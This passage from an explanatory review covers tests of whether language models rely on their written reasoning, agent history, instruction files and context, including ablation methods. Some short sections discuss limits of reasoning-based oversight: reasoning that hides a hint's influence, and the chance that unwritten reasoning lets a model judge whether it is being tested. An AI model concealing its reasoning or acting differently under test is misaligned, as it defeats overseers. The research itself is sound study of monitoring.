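The models above are small, but *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, by Saffarini, tested eleven frontier models by planting errors in their reasoning. In about a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. The reasoning didn't necessarily drive the answer in the other four-fifths, because that group also includes any trial in which the model couldn't repeat the corrupted reasoning.

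### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a cheaper method that works on commercial models. They split each piece of reasoning into sentences and measured how often deleting one sentence changed the model's answer, which they call necessity. They also measured how often showing the model only one sentence led to the original answer, which they call sufficiency. On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a necessity of 1.7% and a sufficiency of 88.9%, and they conclude that reasoning like this is decorative.

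The conclusion doesn't follow if the steps repeat one another, because the reasoning as a whole can be necessary even when no single step is. Suppose a solution has ten sentences and the decisive result appears in two of them, once where the model works it out and once in the closing line. Deleting any one sentence leaves at least one copy, so each sentence's necessity is zero. Deleting five at random removes both copies 22% of the time, deleting eight does 62% of the time, and deleting all ten always does.

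Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection. If a model has k independent routes to its answer, they argue, one deletion can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The paper takes this to mean that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality sets a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum, and two would be enough to bring necessity down to zero.

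Their own results include a clear counterexample. The gain in the table is the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy of direct answers.

| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gain from reasoning | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1 | 10.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM8K | +55 | 3.6% | 93.4% |

Deleting a single step had less effect on the task where the reasoning added 55 points than on the one where it added nothing. Basu and Chakraborty call the GSM8K pattern "scaffolding", meaning that the reasoning helps but its steps are interchangeable. The sufficiency figure suggests a simpler explanation, that the model may often have solved the problem again, since each test also included the original question. DeepSeek's solutions averaged seven steps, so one step alone is unlikely to provide the whole benefit.

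The 1.7% for Claude Opus could therefore mean that the model already knew the answers, that its reasoning steps overlapped, or that it worked the answers out from scratch. Testing the same questions with reasoning blocked would help distinguish these explanations, but the medical results for Claude Opus don't include such a test.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% on film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as genuine reasoning, but its sufficiency was 1.6%. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time, so the software probably failed to find an answer in most of these replies and counted them as changes. A similar fault had already affected the study's news-sorting test, where Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the code that reads answers.

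This also weakens their claim that steps matter because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Apart from o4-mini, the evidence comes mainly from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned from another model's outputs.

One of their experiments is more persuasive because it changed the task and kept the method the same. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's verdict 3% of the time when the invented reviews contained a single clue, and 35% of the time when they contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Single deletions can therefore detect when each sentence contains information the others lack.

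Other researchers have tried to allow for overlap. *ICE* (2026) proposes deleting or keeping random groups of steps, but its results are only preliminary so far. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) treats any step that states the answer outright as a shortcut that can spoil a test of sufficiency. In *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta separate the information about the answer that two neighbouring steps share from the information that only one of them provides. A more sensitive measurement also helps. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt one step and record how far the model's confidence falls, which can detect an effect too small to change the answer.

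Late steps may also be removable because the model has already settled on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) asked several families of reasoning models for an answer after each step. The models typically moved from changeable guesses to a stable, confident answer suddenly, often in one step and well before the reasoning ended. The researchers trained classifiers on the network's activity to detect that point. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. In such cases the model needs only the first part of its reasoning, and averaging over all steps obscures this difference.

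### Bypassing the text inside the network

A model might also write out its reasoning and compute the answer by a separate path. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, looked for this in a pilot study published in February 2026. They ran a model with reasoning in its context, then replaced the network's activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from a run without reasoning. As a control, they did the same at random other tokens. The two drops in this formula are falls in the log-probability of a fixed reference answer:

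mediated influence = (drop from reasoning tokens − drop from control tokens) ÷ (sum of the two drops)

Negative values count as zero. A value near zero means that the answer bypassed the reasoning.

Both factual questions scored 0, the three logic questions scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56, and the arithmetic questions ranged from 0 to 0.13. This fits the pattern in Kurtulush's comparison, but the pilot covers only eight prompts on a model with half a billion weights. Even with the reasoning, the model gave each reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, so the method was measuring changes in text that the model would almost never have produced. The result illustrates how a bypass might show up, but it is very weak evidence of how common bypasses are.

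### Need falls as models improve

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model stops needing its reasoning once a task becomes easy for it. They compared answers with and without reasoning across models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, removing the reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. The smallest models didn't fit the trend because reasoning hardly helped them. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, answers changed less often for larger models and, within each model, for easier sums.

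Training matters as well as size. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning on commonsense, law-school and science questions. Distilled reasoning models changed their answers 65% of the time, against 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The distilled models were more uncertain at the start and often corrected their initial answers. When the models trained by reinforcement learning changed an answer, the change was more often a correction than it was for the chat models.

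A test of need for the strongest models has to ask how hard a task can be before they fail without writing. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this for 14 models on 43 sets of questions, and blocked all written reasoning. They related each model's success to the time a person needs for the task, using a curve of this form:

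probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5, the newest model in the June 2026 study, h was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the central trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

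The minutes are approximate because only some human times were measured, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the others. Some questions also test recall, so a model can answer them quickly without reasoning. But a reasoning model may do badly only because a forced short answer is unfamiliar, so Ward and colleagues present their figures as a lower bound.

Written reasoning remains important at the frontier. An earlier study by the evaluation group METR found that the time horizon for software tasks with reasoning allowed had doubled every 182 days. If both trends held, the ratio of the horizon with reasoning to the horizon without it would double about once a year. Models would eventually be able to do any given task without written reasoning, but they would depend on it more and more for the hardest tasks they could do. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

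Newer models can also use filler text, which did nothing for the one that Lanham and colleagues tested. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models easy competition maths problems and made them answer at once. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them. When the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, it solved 51%, and placeholder Latin worked equally well, as did stating the problem five times. The effect was often larger on generated arithmetic, but it varied greatly between models:

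| Model | Problem only | With filler | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. It doesn't add sequential steps, because the experimenter fixed the text in advance and the network can't use it to feed results back into the bottom layer. That may be why the benefit is modest. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write out its reasoning, and filler produced only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Still, an overseer can no longer assume that uninformative text doesn't help a model compute its answer.

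### What overseers can ask for

Blocking all written reasoning is the first test to run when the goal is to make that reasoning necessary, because it is the only one of these tests that directly measures whether the model needs it. The result applies only to the model and kind of task tested, and a more capable successor may not need the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest using a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters more than peak performance. Ward and colleagues want AI companies to track how much their models can do without written reasoning, which is easy to measure.

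High scores on single-deletion and planted-error tests are a poor target. A good solution often reaches its result twice and corrects a wrong number along the way, so its answer would survive both tests and its reasoning would look decorative. Relying closely on written reasoning also leaves a model open to tampering, as with any other input. Basu and Chakraborty found weak evidence of this in 11 models. Those with a higher value of necessity × (1 − sufficiency) more often agreed with a wrong conclusion attached to their own reasoning, although a correlation of 0.53 in so small a sample could be chance.

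Korbak and colleagues' warning that the written reasoning may be incomplete also has some support. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues put a hint in the question, the reasoning of some distilled models helped lead them to the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint.

Models also need written reasoning most on long problems, while some of the decisions overseers care about most are short. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a model to plan a long deception or collude with other copies of itself.

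## Reasoning history and standing instructions in agents

When a model answers a single question, it can discard its reasoning once the answer is finished. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, may still need reasoning it wrote an hour earlier. At each step, the model reads the history, writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

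The model knows only as much about its earlier steps as the software sends back. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, sets out two ways to build the next history:

reasoning kept: new history = old history + reasoning + action + result

reasoning dropped: new history = old history + action + result

In the second case, the model can see what it did but not why.

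One motive for dropping the reasoning is to reduce how much text the model has to process, since it reads the history again on every call. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning can take up most of the context in a long task. Often, though, the reasoning is dropped unintentionally. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) explains that OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface drops reasoning between calls. Many other companies' models accept requests in the same format, so an application that uses it can lose the reasoning while the agent keeps working and seems only a little less capable.

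Some interfaces now reject such requests. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 returns an error if a tool call in the current turn comes back without its original signature. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check, which the company added to its newest models to stop competitors from extracting the models' reasoning. The request fails if someone has edited the part of the conversation that precedes a block of reasoning. But if the reasoning came from an unlinked account, the interface drops it and continues without an error.

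OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that editing earlier history also causes the interface to drop reasoning. OpenAI warns that answers can get worse and that the model may spend extra tokens repeating earlier work. If the model redoes the work successfully, the loss will raise the bill without lowering the test score.

### What dropping the reasoning costs

A week after releasing its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) reported that many applications were failing to send back its earlier reasoning. It published these scores to show the effect:

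| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (questions that need several tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax doesn't explain why the performance loss varies so much. Perhaps a coding agent can recover more easily because its progress remains visible in the edited files and test results.

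The May 2026 technical report describes an ablation that removed the reasoning from all earlier turns before each call. It reports consistent gains from keeping the reasoning but gives no figures. It also lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

MiniMax ran these tests itself and used the results to recommend its own interface. The scores also show only how much worse M2 does when its earlier reasoning is removed. M2 learned from examples in which reasoning alternated with actions, and MiniMax reports no results for a comparable model trained without access to its earlier reasoning. Such a model might have learned to put its plans in visible messages, in which case much of M2's 23-point loss on Tau² would come from not having learned to work without that reasoning. It might also have done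 as badly as M2 did without the reasoning.

Tests of other models suggest smaller effects. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a related customer-service test, when OpenAI's newer interface preserved its reasoning. Liu and colleagues, who did not develop the models they tested, found that two small Qwen3 models gained about 3–5% on tasks with several rounds of tool calls. They averaged three runs, which matters because changing the random seed alone could move scores by up to about 3%.

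The format of the history had a larger effect in the same study. Putting the whole conversation into one user message, instead of the model's normal sequence of turns, lowered scores by about 6–8% even though the information was the same. An experiment that removes reasoning may therefore also measure the effect of an unfamiliar format.

Keeping earlier reasoning doesn't always help. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations with simulated people. They tried ordinary messages, with and without the earlier reasoning, and a tool format in which each of the model's remarks was a tool call and the simulated person's reply was its result.

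| Outcome | Messages, reasoning dropped | Messages, reasoning kept | Tool format, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a social goal (score) | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (score) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation obtained, out of $2 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's margin in a price negotiation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Including the earlier reasoning in ordinary messages improved only the negotiation results. Results for social goals and donations declined, but by little enough that it could be chance. The tool format gave the best result on all four tasks. Perhaps the model learned to use its earlier reasoning in tool tasks and does so best in that format, much as the mathematics skill in Lyu and colleagues' experiment worked best with the wording used in training. But Chen and colleagues did not test the tool format without the reasoning, so it is unknown how much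 the reasoning contributed.

Developers can also change this input by accident when they switch models. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, Claude Opus 4.5 and later keep all earlier reasoning by default, while Opus 4.1 and earlier keep only the last turn's.

### A bug that kept erasing the reasoning

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lost this input by accident. Claude Code normally keeps its reasoning in the history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also caches recently processed history, which makes the next call cheaper. After a long enough pause, the cache expires and the system has to process the whole history again.

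On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming a session cheaper. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. Because of a bug, it cleared the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the software cleared even the reasoning from the current turn.

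Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Removing text from the history was meant to save money, but it probably increased costs because it made the cache useless from that point on. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

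The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only after an hour's pause, so a test that runs a fresh session without a pause would miss it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

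Another change made the complaints harder to interpret. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The two changes affected different groups of sessions at overlapping times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in user feedback.

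In the product-manual example, tests missed the dependence because they always included the manual page. Here, the ordinary tests probably included the earlier reasoning because they never reached the conditions that removed it. A test of an agent therefore has to include pauses and resumed sessions if real users have them. It would also help to check directly what text the software sends to the model, since a missing block of reasoning is easier to spot there than in a slightly worse answer. (Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.)

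### A length limit that passed its tests

The same account describes a line in the system prompt that made the agent worse. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the model on April 16.

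While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so both models did better without it. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

The original tests included the instruction but apparently had no tasks that it harmed, or too few to reveal the effect. Anthropic does not explain how the limit made the models worse. One possibility is that the text between tool calls was useful to the model later, because it becomes part of the history, and the limit left the model with less of it.

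The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many tests it ran or how much their scores normally vary. The worst result from a large set can look bad by chance, although a drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic says the limit hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes, and removing one line at a time can miss such combinations. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

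### Instruction files in code repositories

Developers often give coding agents a second set of standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file usually describes a repository (a project's collection of code), its conventions and its test commands. The agent's software loads the file into the context. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 60,000 public repositories with such a file.

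Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, and 138 new tasks from 12 less-known repositories. Only those 12 repositories came with instruction files written by their developers. The agents worked without an instruction file, with one written by a model and, where available, with the developers' file. The changes below are relative to working without a file, averaged over the four agents.

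| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is large enough to rule out chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Gloaguen and colleagues' revised results don't support the stronger claim in their earlier abstract that instruction files generally reduce success.

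The files still strongly influenced how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. GPT-5.2 wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning. Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help the agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. The instructions seem to have created extra work that rarely changed whether the agent solved the task.

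Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also tested whether it matters how an agent receives the instructions. Khatri removed the file from the repository and either gave the agent nothing, put the full text in its prompt or supplied reference pages to read when needed. Each agent attempted each task three times under each condition. These are the percentages of attempts that passed hidden tests:

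| Agent | No instructions | Full file in the prompt | Pages read on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

Khatri estimates that any true effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits are tentative, because Khatri also calculates that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. On most of the tasks, an agent either always passed or always failed, so the instructions could rarely have changed the result. On four tasks that Codex sometimes solved, it passed 58% of attempts without instructions and 42% with either kind, a difference of only two attempts out of twelve.

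Khatri examined attempts that had nearly passed and found that the agents usually lacked engineering skill rather than information about the repository. In one case, the agent had to write code that refreshed a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. An instruction file about the repository would not have corrected that choice.

An average near zero can also hide useful instructions. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it could mean that the files have little effect, that benefits and harms cancel out, or that the experiment was too small. One file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude Code averaged 2.44 full test runs and 2,066 seconds per attempt, compared with 3.67 runs and 2,689 seconds without any instructions. This comparison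 covers only five tasks, and Khatri looked for the explanation after seeing the results.

Such differences may help explain why studies disagree about resource use. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared the same tasks with and without the file and, as Khatri reports, found that agents ran for less time and produced less output with it. An instruction to avoid slow tests can save time, but one to run extra checks will add work.

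These experiments measure what a file adds for an existing agent, not whether training made the agent depend on it. They also mostly use files that were accurate at the time. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines real files that direct agents to a path that has since moved. It measures task success, visits to the old path and tokens used, because an agent may waste effort on an outdated instruction and still finish the task.

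None of these studies tests an agent without its saved memory, the notes it keeps from earlier work. Memory could matter more than an instruction file, since it can record failed attempts that leave no trace in the code. The MiniMax report describes an agent that wrote a memory file and criticised its own work after each round of a 24-hour test on 22 machine-learning competitions. Its medal rate rose over the day to an average of 66.6% across three trials. The report gives no comparison without the memory file, so the improvement may have come partly or entirely from more time and attempts.

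## Measuring dependence by removing or replacing the input

Anthropic found the harmful length limit in its coding agent by deleting lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning its tests. The results of this method depend on choices that are easy to overlook, especially what replaces the deleted text.

### A basic procedure

Suppose the firm in the product-manual example wants to know how much its model depends on the manual page. It could proceed like this:

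1. Choose the unit to remove, such as the whole page, a paragraph or a sentence. It should be something that could really go missing or change. Parts the task can't do without should stay in place. In an example from Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, ordinary removal gave 92% of the credit for an answer to the user's question, because a model can't answer a question it hasn't seen.
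2. Choose what replaces it: nothing, a blank, a random page of the same kind, or a page that contradicts the original.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the questions, instructions, model version and scoring. Check the exact text that reaches the model.
4. Run every question several times in each condition, because answers can vary even when nothing has changed.
5. Compare the results question by question. Count the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, as well as the averages.

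Each replacement tests something different:

| Replacement | What it tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How well the model manages without the page | The prompt may be unlike anything in training |
| A blank or placeholder | The same, with the layout kept | The placeholder may itself be unfamiliar |
| A random page of the same kind | Whether the model needs this page or just any page | The wrong page may distract the model or make it decline to answer |
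| A contradicting page | Whether the model follows the page or its memory | A model can follow a page that it doesn't need |

As with retrieved documents, deleting the page won't show that the model copied a fact from it if the model could also have recalled that fact. Replacing the page with one that contradicts the fact can reveal the copying.

### A wrong article can be worse than none

Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, compared several of these conditions on multiple-choice epidemiology questions they generated from research articles. Set A asks for facts stated in an article. Set B requires the model to combine several findings, and set C asks for a conclusion from the article's discussion section, which the model doesn't see. Each set has just under 480 questions.

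They gave four models the right article, a random article from the same set, no article, or only the answer options without the question. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right options. These are the ranges across the four models, in per cent:

| Set | Right article | Wrong article | No article | Options only | One option picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
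| A | 77–91 | about 0 | 2–13 | about 0 | 31 |
| B | 23–73 | 13–45 | 18–54 | 0–17 | 21 |
| C | 20–66 | 0–13 | 4–47 | 0–7 | 22 |

On sets A and C, the models did worse with a wrong article than with none, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on the article. But few of these failures were wrong choices, because 82% to 100% of the answers given with the wrong article were empty. The prompt had told the models that a question might have no correct option, so an empty answer was a reasonable response to an article about something else. The model that answered "Not enough information" about Kaepernick's team declined in a similar way.

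Declining to answer probably lowered other scores as well. GPT-5-mini got only 1.5% of set A right without an article, while picking one option at random would have scored 31%. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how much epidemiology it knows. The options-only test has the same weakness, since models may score near zero because they refused to guess, even if the options contained clues. On sets B and C, where each question has one right answer, forcing the models to choose one option would be a better test.

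Set B gave more varied results:

| Model | Right article | No article | Wrong article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4 | 53.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.1 | 43.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.2 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0 | 17.6 | 13.0 |

DeepSeek scores 20 points higher with the right article than with no article, and 47 points higher than with a wrong one. An operator needs the first figure if their search tool sometimes returns nothing, and the second if it sometimes returns the wrong article.

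GPT-5-mini's score hardly changed. The model may have already learned the subject in training, or it may have inferred the answer from the question and options together. Wei and colleagues say their controls can't separate these explanations. The scores also don't show that GPT-5-mini made no use of the article. Editing the article to support a different option would test whether the model used it.

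Scoring can also distort the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19% on set C with the article and 30% without it, so removing the article appeared to help. Wei and colleagues think the long input made the model select extra options alongside the right one, which exact scoring counts as a failure.

### Separating lost information from surprise

Removing part of an input can lower a model's score because the model has lost useful information, or because the altered input is unlike its training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the distortion from the second cause missingness bias. The researchers gave ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, photographs with square patches blacked out. When they covered parts of a flatworm photo, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It made such mistakes even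 when they covered the least relevant patches first, so it was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares.

Jain and colleagues could remove parts of an image more cleanly with a vision transformer, which reads an image as separate patches. They left the patches out entirely, and the network's answer usually stayed the same or changed to something related, such as a sea slug. Text is easier to remove than part of a photo, because deleting a sentence needn't leave a gap. But a prompt that still tells the model to use the page below, when the page is gone, may be as unfamiliar to the model as a black square.

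Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer before and after random removals:

missingness bias = sum over possible answers of q × log(q/p)

Here p is the share of original inputs that get a certain answer, and q is the share after the removals. Suppose a classifier calls half of a set of brain scans healthy, but 90% of them after removing random patches. The bias is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. If the proportions stayed the same, the bias would be zero, even if the classifier was guessing. A low value rules out a skew towards certain answers but doesn't show that the model is using what remains of the input.

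An experimenter can reduce this bias by using a more realistic replacement, choosing a network that can skip missing parts, or training the model on inputs with random gaps. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces its output scores z with Wz + b, where W and b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. In their medical tests, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

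The correction works best with a short, fixed list of answers and requires access to the model's output scores, so it doesn't suit free text from a commercial model. Language models may also be harder to fix by retraining. Training on inputs with gaps left a bias below 0.03 on all six collections of images and tables, but Llama-3.1-8B had biases of 0.15 and 0.17 on two sets of medical questions after the same kind of training.

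*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. So only about 13 of the 76 points lost came from missing information that retraining couldn't make up for, and the other 63 came from giving the original network a kind of image it hadn't been trained on.

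Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to evaluate methods that rank the parts of an input by importance. In a small test with artificial data, only 4 of 16 features were informative, and they removed the useless ones first. Accuracy dropped quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the useless features look important, but when they retrained it, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

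A drawback of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the new network isn't the one they set out to study and may use information that the original ignored. ROAR therefore shows what a network could do with the remaining input, which may not be what the original network did. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

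When retraining is too expensive, the firm could delete a page of similar length that is unrelated to the question, which is a reasonable substitute. If this lowers accuracy as much as deleting the useful page does, most of the drop probably comes from the disruption of deleting a page.

The firm should correct for surprise only when it wants to know how much the model was using the information on the page. If it wants to know what customers will experience when the manual database is down, the surprise is part of the damage and belongs in the result.

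### Duplicated information

Removing one input at a time fails when two inputs contain the same fact. The invented scores below compare this case with one where the model needs both documents, such as when the first names a product's manufacturer and the second gives the manufacturer's address.

| Documents in the context | Two copies of one fact | Two facts needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 90 |
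| First only | 90 | 40 |
| Second only | 90 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Drop from removing either one | 0 | 50 |
| Shapley value of each | 25 | 25 |

With two copies of the document in the input, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 50 points. An experimenter who removes one document at a time would conclude that the model depends on neither. The same mistake can happen when they delete single steps from a chain of thought in which the result appears twice.

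The direct remedy is subset ablation, or removing units in combination as well as one by one. Two documents give four combinations to test, but 20 give 1,048,576. Experimenters can reduce the number by grouping documents that contain the same fact and removing each group together. They can also remove more and more of the context and look for a sudden drop in accuracy, as Hooker and colleagues suggest, since accuracy may not fall until the last copy of a fact is removed.

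Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the units. Imagine adding the documents to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order:

Shapley value of a document = average change in the score when that document is added, over all orders

With two copies, whichever document comes first adds 50 points and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 25. When the model needs both documents, the first adds nothing and the second adds 50, so each value is again 25. Shapley values reveal the dependence that single removals miss, but they can't distinguish a duplicate from a document the model can't do without. An operator who might lose one document needs to know which it is, because losing it would leave the score unchanged in the first case and lower it by 50 points in the second. The scores for the combinations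 are therefore worth publishing along with the averages.

Sengupta and colleagues developed a different method, RISE, for contexts with a lot of repetition. They published it in February 2026. It scores each unit by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context already provides:

RISE score = I(unit; output | all other units) ÷ the sum of this quantity over all units

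I stands for conditional mutual information, which is zero when the unit doesn't help predict the output once all the other units are known. Conditioning on the other units prevents a safety instruction that appears five times from looking five times as important. However, Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, so RISE would miss the dependence in the two-copies example, just as single removals do.

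Treating the copies as one group solves this, and the paper's appendix includes a version of the score for groups. Someone still has to find the copies first, which is harder when they are paraphrases. The experimental evidence for RISE is also thin. In a test that used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, the two results reported for RISE were identical to those from removing one unit at a time.

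### Random removals and a fitted model

A long context may contain a hundred sentences, far too many for testing every combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of each sentence from a small random sample of combinations. Their method starts with an answer that the model has already written and asks which sentences in the context led to it:

1. Make a random version of the context by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
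2. Calculate the probability p that the model would write the same answer with this version.
3. Repeat this for a few dozen random versions.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the results from which sentences were present.

The formula is linear:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if the sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't, and its weight w is the sentence's score. The left-hand side converts a probability, which must be between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value and so suits a linear formula better. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, which is also why a small number of samples is enough. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 random versions. The number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number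 of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

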